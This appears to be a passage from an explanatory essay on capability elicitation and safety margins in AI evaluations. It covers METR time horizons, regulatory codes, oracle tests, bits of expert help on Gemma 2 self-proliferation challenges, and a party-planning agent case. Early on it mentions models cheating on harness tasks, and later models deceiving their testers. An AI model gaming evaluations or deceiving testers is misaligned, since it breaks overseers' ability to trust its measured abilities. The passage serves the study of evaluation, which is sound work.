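| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also noted that the wording of the harness's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so changing the harness could alter the measured horizon without changing the model's ability to do the tasks.

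Safety margins were simpler when models were weaker. In its 2024 protocol, METR suggested that a model with a horizon under one hour was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe, even if its developer then scaled it up fourfold. The 2024 horizon used a slightly different formula, but GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is far longer than one hour on all three estimates. This doesn't make the model dangerous, but it does mean that an assessor needs a more detailed argument.

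In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR judged that further development would pose low risk, based on an aggressive projection of the time horizon over the next six months. This projection allows for better aids as well as better models, provided progress continues roughly as before. METR could not rule out a sharp break in the trend, and it relied partly on OpenAI's own statements about how well it had elicited the model's capabilities.

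### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has the most explicit requirement on elicitation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign must use at least state-of-the-art methods and limit the risk that a model deceives its testers. Their elicitation must also match what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. The methods can include further training and changes to the harness, tools, prompts and amount of computation.

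Under the code, companies must also judge whether the risks are acceptable before continuing development or deployment, using risk levels with built-in safety margins, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

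The "state of the art" changes, so a test that met that standard in early 2026 might not meet it a year later. The requirement to match what likely misusers can do is more informative. A criminal who rents access to a model can write a harness but can't retrain the model, whereas a government that steals the weights can do both.

Companies have expressed their margins in different ways. Davidson and colleagues describe a numerical margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy. A model passed a dangerous task if it succeeded just 10% of the time, and it reached the threshold if it passed half of the tasks. Under a later version, Anthropic would instead judge whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This wording covers ordinary improvements in public harnesses, but leaves out surprising ones and those that only a few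 groups have.

The early versions also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. In February 2026, Anthropic moved away from this system of fixed capability levels. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, provides for risk reports and review of them by outside experts. A reviewer can ask which aids the testers tried and how much improvement they allowed for, information that a single pass mark would not provide.

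### Choosing a margin

Too small a margin could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. Developers cannot recall published weights, so the margin for an open-weight model has to cover every aid that people might add for years afterwards. A company that keeps the weights and sells access can monitor use and withdraw the model if a new harness makes it more dangerous. Davidson and colleagues suggest that such monitoring reduces the need for a large margin.

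The margin can also be too large. Even a very weak model would appear to succeed at a dangerous task if assessors imagined it had a sufficiently helpful aid, such as complete instructions. If they counted such aids, they would have to restrict every model, and their warnings would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones. Assessors should therefore count an aid only if the people in question could plausibly build it in the time the assessment covers, without already having the ability the test is meant to measure.

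The pattern of an agent's failures can help testers decide how much to allow for future aids. If the agent finds the right approach and then loses track of it, a better memory might be enough, and many people know how to build one. If it never finds the right approach, even with plenty of time and a complete record of its work, an ordinary harness is less likely to help. Testers can also simulate the missing aid, for example by having a person supply the information it would provide.

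Looking harder for better aids also creates a problem. In a LessWrong discussion of the post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one participant objected that public capability testing creates false confidence if testers elicit too little, and shows everyone how to make models more capable if they succeed. Another participant replied that METR's improvements had been tiny compared with OpenAI's own training, so the second risk may be small in practice. Testers can also reduce that risk by publishing the score and the general method but not the harness.

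Developers could also keep margins smaller by testing more often. Most assessments happen when a company has a new model, but better harnesses can appear between models. If a developer also retested whenever a substantially better kind of harness appeared, the margin would have to cover only the improvements possible before the next test.

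## How to imagine an aid that has not been built

A safety margin has to cover aids that nobody has built yet, and existing harnesses are only a partial guide to what those might be. One way to find candidates is to imagine a capable person with the same limit as the agent, ask what aid that person would want, and then check by hand whether it would help.

### A skilled worker with no new memories

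Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, suggests thinking about someone with plenty of knowledge and skill who can't learn anything new. Such people exist, but the condition is rare because it requires damage to the same region on both sides of the brain. Skill can survive severe memory loss. *Profound loss of general knowledge in retrograde amnesia* describes an artist with profound amnesia whose new drawings are still recognisably hers.

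With written instructions, this worker could do simple office tasks, but would struggle with anything the instructions left out. A normal data-entry worker gradually learns which errors are common, and a supervisor only has to tell them once that two fields often get swapped. The worker with amnesia needs written warnings about this and every other exception, and somebody has to think of them all in advance. The worker would also have to solve the same problem afresh every time it came up, and might not manage it the second time. On a long project, they wouldn't know which parts they had finished. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* quotes a similar comparison from Anthropic, to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and remember nothing of the previous shift.

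Notes would solve part of this, since the worker could write down the swapped fields after discovering them. But a note helps only if the worker reads it at the right moment. Baldwin and Powell (2014) point out in *Google Calendar* that remembering to check a paper notebook is itself a memory task.

Baldwin and Powell worked with JA, a 43-year-old man with severe memory problems after a head injury. JA refused to use a diary because he believed people would think less of him. The researchers therefore first agreed with him and his wife on six requirements for an aid. Two of these were that it had to be discreet and that it had to tell him what he needed to do rather than just make a noise. They settled on calendar alerts sent as text messages to the phone he already owned.

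They then compared each of six weeks without alerts with each of six weeks with them. In 90% of these 36 pairs, counting a tie as half, JA forgot a smaller share of his appointments and other commitments in the week with alerts. When he mislaid his phone for a week, the share he forgot rose to 33%. After he found it, he forgot none for the rest of the study.

The comparison with a model is imperfect in several ways. Over three days, a patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories of events, got better at drawing while looking in a mirror, even though he didn't remember having done it before. Stanley and Krakauer (2013) stress in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* that he needed fresh instructions each time, but the practice had still changed something in his brain. Practice changes nothing in a model with fixed weights, so in this respect the model is more limited than H.M.

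In other respects it is better off. There is no evidence that H.M. ever made reminders for himself, and *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia II* suggests that he may have found notes hard to write and to understand later. Language models read and write easily. According to *Memory rehabilitation*, a review of treatments, people also have to know they have a memory problem before they will use an external aid. A harness can put the notes into every prompt, whether or not the model would have retrieved them.

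### From a failed attempt to a tested aid

The thought experiment produces ideas for aids, many of which won't work. A tester can sort them like this:

1. Read the full records of several failed attempts, as METR's guidelines also recommend, rather than just the scores.
2. Find the first mistake that the agent never recovered from, and name the ability it lacked at that point.
3. Ask what a capable person who lacked that ability would want.
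4. Have a person supply a perfect version of the ability by hand. This is the oracle test.
5. If that helps, build the cheapest version that might do the same job.
6. Try the cheap version on held-out tasks.
7. Remove it again and see whether the results get worse.
8. Record what it cost and whose knowledge it contains.

The second step is easy to get wrong because a failure can appear long after its cause. For instance, a better pathfinder would only have taken o3 to the wrong corner of the Pokémon laboratory faster, because the mistake was in o3's notes.

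A tester should repeat the seventh step for each new model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the parts of a harness as assumptions about what the model can't do, which go out of date. For example, the context resets used for Sonnet 4.5 were no longer needed with Opus 4.5. Anthropic now stores the record of events separately from the harness, partly because its engineers can't predict how future models will need their context managed.

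JA's calendar shows why the last step matters. He learned to enter events himself, but a researcher entered all of them during the six weeks of alerts. The results are good evidence that JA could act on a prompt, but they don't show whether he could have kept the calendar up to date alone.

### What an oracle test can show

Suppose an agent completes 6 of 20 tasks alone, and 13 when a person with a complete record of the run answers any question it has about what happened earlier. A tool that answers the same questions should add at most seven tasks, apart from chance. If a simple notes file raises the score to 10, a more elaborate version should add at most about three more.

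The person has to supply only the missing ability, which takes some discipline. They can answer when the agent asks about an allergy, but if they mention the allergy just before the agent orders the cake, they also supply the judgement that it matters now. It is worth running both versions, because an agent that succeeds with the first needs a searchable record, while one that succeeds only with the second needs something closer to JA's alerts. The second agent might never search the record, just as coding models often ignored the retrieval tool that Fan and colleagues gave them.

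An oracle test can also miss a useful aid. If an agent forgets the allergy and has no way to phone the bakery, fixing either problem alone won't produce a suitable cake, so each aid will look worthless. The tester can avoid this by supplying every ability that seems to be missing, then withdrawing them one at a time. For a memory aid, some tasks should also depend on facts the agent can't look up again.

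If the agent still fails with all this help, the tester has either misjudged what the agent lacks or found a problem that these aids won't fix, and it takes less work to find this out before building anything.

### Counting the help in bits

In an oracle test, the tester can record whether the agent succeeded and also count how much information the person had to supply before it did. Google DeepMind used this measure in its 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities, which Phuong and colleagues designed.

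The unit is the bit, which is enough information to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. Suppose an agent has found eight bakeries and has no idea which one can make a cake without nuts. A person who names the right one supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits, because halving eight three times leaves one. Ruling out four of them would supply one bit. More generally, if the agent would have chosen correctly with probability *p*, telling it the answer supplies −log₂ *p* bits. An agent that already had a 50% chance of picking the right bakery needs only one bit.

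*Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's report on a family of models with public weights, gives results for three models on ten self-proliferation challenges. Self-proliferation is an agent's ability to copy itself to other machines and obtain the resources to keep running. One challenge was to set up a language model on a cloud server.

| Model | Challenges passed | Intermediate steps completed | Expert help needed for all ten |
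|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 bits |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 bits |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 bits |

The pass rate doesn't distinguish these models, but Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 15% less help than Gemini 1.0 Ultra. All three were still far from success, since even 11,046 bits averages about 1,100 per challenge, as much information as 370 choices among eight options. An assessor who tracked the amount of help needed by successive models could see them getting closer to a dangerous ability before any of them had it.

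Bits measure the amount of help but not how hard it is to obtain. A ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits, and anyone can look it up. Whether an approach to a research problem will work is only one bit if the odds are even, but finding out might take an expert months. The number of bits also depends on the expert, because a better one may think of a shorter hint.

It therefore helps to list what the person supplied as well as record the total. If most of the bits were phone numbers and addresses, a web search could replace the person, and the agent probably needs only one simple aid to succeed. If most were decisions about what to try next, no obvious tool would do the same job.

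### A birthday party for 20 guests

In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave an 80% chance that AI would be able to organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year. The agent would have to find a time that suits the guests of honour, write the invitation, keep track of replies, and order food, a cake and decorations that fit the budget and everyone's dietary restrictions. By August, she wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that the result was unclear. Every component seemed to exist, but she hadn't seen an agent do the whole task. She thought an agent might manage it with a more carefully built harness and more computation than anyone would want to pay for at a child's party.

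Small error rates could explain why an agent whose components all work still fails to organise a party. Suppose a party takes 40 steps that all have to go right. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time would organise 45% of parties without a mistake, and one that is right 99.5% of the time would organise 82%. Cotra gave only a 20% chance to a wedding with 100 guests, and in August still considered it far off. If such a wedding takes 400 steps, even the better agent would succeed only 13% of the time. The step counts are invented, and an organiser can repair many mistakes. Still, checks and reminders that cut the error rate per step could plausibly be enough for the party but far from enough for the wedding.

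The first step of the procedure requires records of failed attempts. The closest public record is AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, which describes what went wrong when a group of agents organised a gathering in San Francisco in 2025 to celebrate a story they had written. The agents included o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now far behind the best models, so the record is more useful as a list of things to check than as a forecast.

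| What went wrong in 2025 | Candidate aid for the party | Test |
|---|---|---|
| O3 invented a budget, and Sonnet negotiated for a venue that turned out to cost $7,500 | A running balance that software updates after each payment | A person types the true balance into the prompt before every purchase |
| O3 invented a mailing list of 93 people, and the agents looked for it for four days | Notes that must link to the email or file they came from | Plant a false note that a guest has accepted, and see whether the agent checks |
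| The agents couldn't phone a library about using its space | A voice-calling service | A person reads out the agent's words on the phone and types back the reply |
| The reply form didn't work until a person pointed it out | A second model call that fills in the form as a guest would | Break the form on purpose and see whether the agent notices |
| Gemini made good artwork and never managed to share it with the others | A list of unfinished jobs that the harness sends at set times | A person sends the reminders, then only answers questions about what is left |

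A party adds some likely failures. For example, a parent may write two days before the party, after the agent has ordered the cake, to say that a child can't eat eggs. The agent might catch this if it had a table with one row per guest and had to compare it with the food order after every new message. The tester could send the same late message in every trial and check what food arrives.

The mailing list shows why an oracle test is worth running before building the obvious aid. Several people repeatedly told the agents that the list had never existed, but the agents kept looking for it. Correct information was not enough, and a better search tool would have helped even less. The agents needed a way to remove a false claim from their notes.

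Bits are a poor measure of how much people helped with the event. The organisers eventually told the agents to give up on a venue and pick a park, an instruction that contained very little information but removed the hardest part of the job. They also provided someone to livestream the event, and a volunteer ran it on the day. Given this help, the attendance of 23 people is weak evidence of what the agents could have done unaided.

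A fairer trial would need many parties, most of which could be imaginary. A tester might write 30 imaginary parties, with people playing the guests and shopkeepers, then use 15 to design the harness and hold out the other 15 to test it. The parent's budget and guest list would not count as help, because a human organiser would need them too. Any other input would count, including approval of a doubtful choice. A few real parties would then show whether the simulation had been too easy.

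The trial should report the price as well as the success rate. If the harness works but each party costs $300 in computation, agents can organise children's parties, but few parents will want them to. The Indian Express' *What a group of AI agents talked about* reports that consumers have started to use assistants such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots to answer emails and book travel. If services like these already include most of the parts of a party harness, its extra cost may fall quickly. What a parent would pay is the wrong limit for a safety assessor to use, because someone planning serious harm might pay far more.

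### Glasses, notebooks and walkthroughs

Some people think a test should include all of these aids. Most people would do their jobs worse without their eyes, and nobody thinks a driver who wears glasses is cheating. Deployed agents keep notes, too. ColonistOne, a marketing agent that runs on a Claude Opus model, told Hindustan Times' *Strange new world* by email that it had about 460 memory notes, most of them rules learned from its own mistakes. A test that removed those notes would not measure the agent as people use it.

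The opposing view is that we usually test people with little help, even for jobs where they will have plenty. A driving examiner lets a candidate wear glasses but wouldn't let a friend in the back seat say when to brake. With enough help, the test would measure the skill of whoever designed the help instead of the agent's. Cotra's forecasts about games allow only a general-purpose harness, because she wants to know whether an agent can try things out and improve over several hours of play. A harness full of strategy for one game would give the agent the results of that learning before it started playing.

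Glasses do the same thing on every road, while the friend in the back seat has to look at this one and make the decisions, so the friend contributes more to the particular drive. That contribution can be measured in bits. A maze with 20 forks, each with two equally likely branches, takes 20 bits to solve. If the designer's notes supply five of them, the agent has to find the other 15 itself, but if the notes supply all 20, it finds none of the route.

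For most real tasks, nobody can count the bits in a harness this exactly. A rough substitute is to ask whether the aid would still work on a different task. That task has to be held out, because a file with a separate walkthrough for each of several games would help in all of them without being general. For example, a designer could test the party harness on a retirement dinner in another city. The running balance, the phone service and the table of guests should all still work, but a list of good bakeries near the original party would not. If the agent did well at the original party because of that list, the designer deserves the credit for finding the bakeries.
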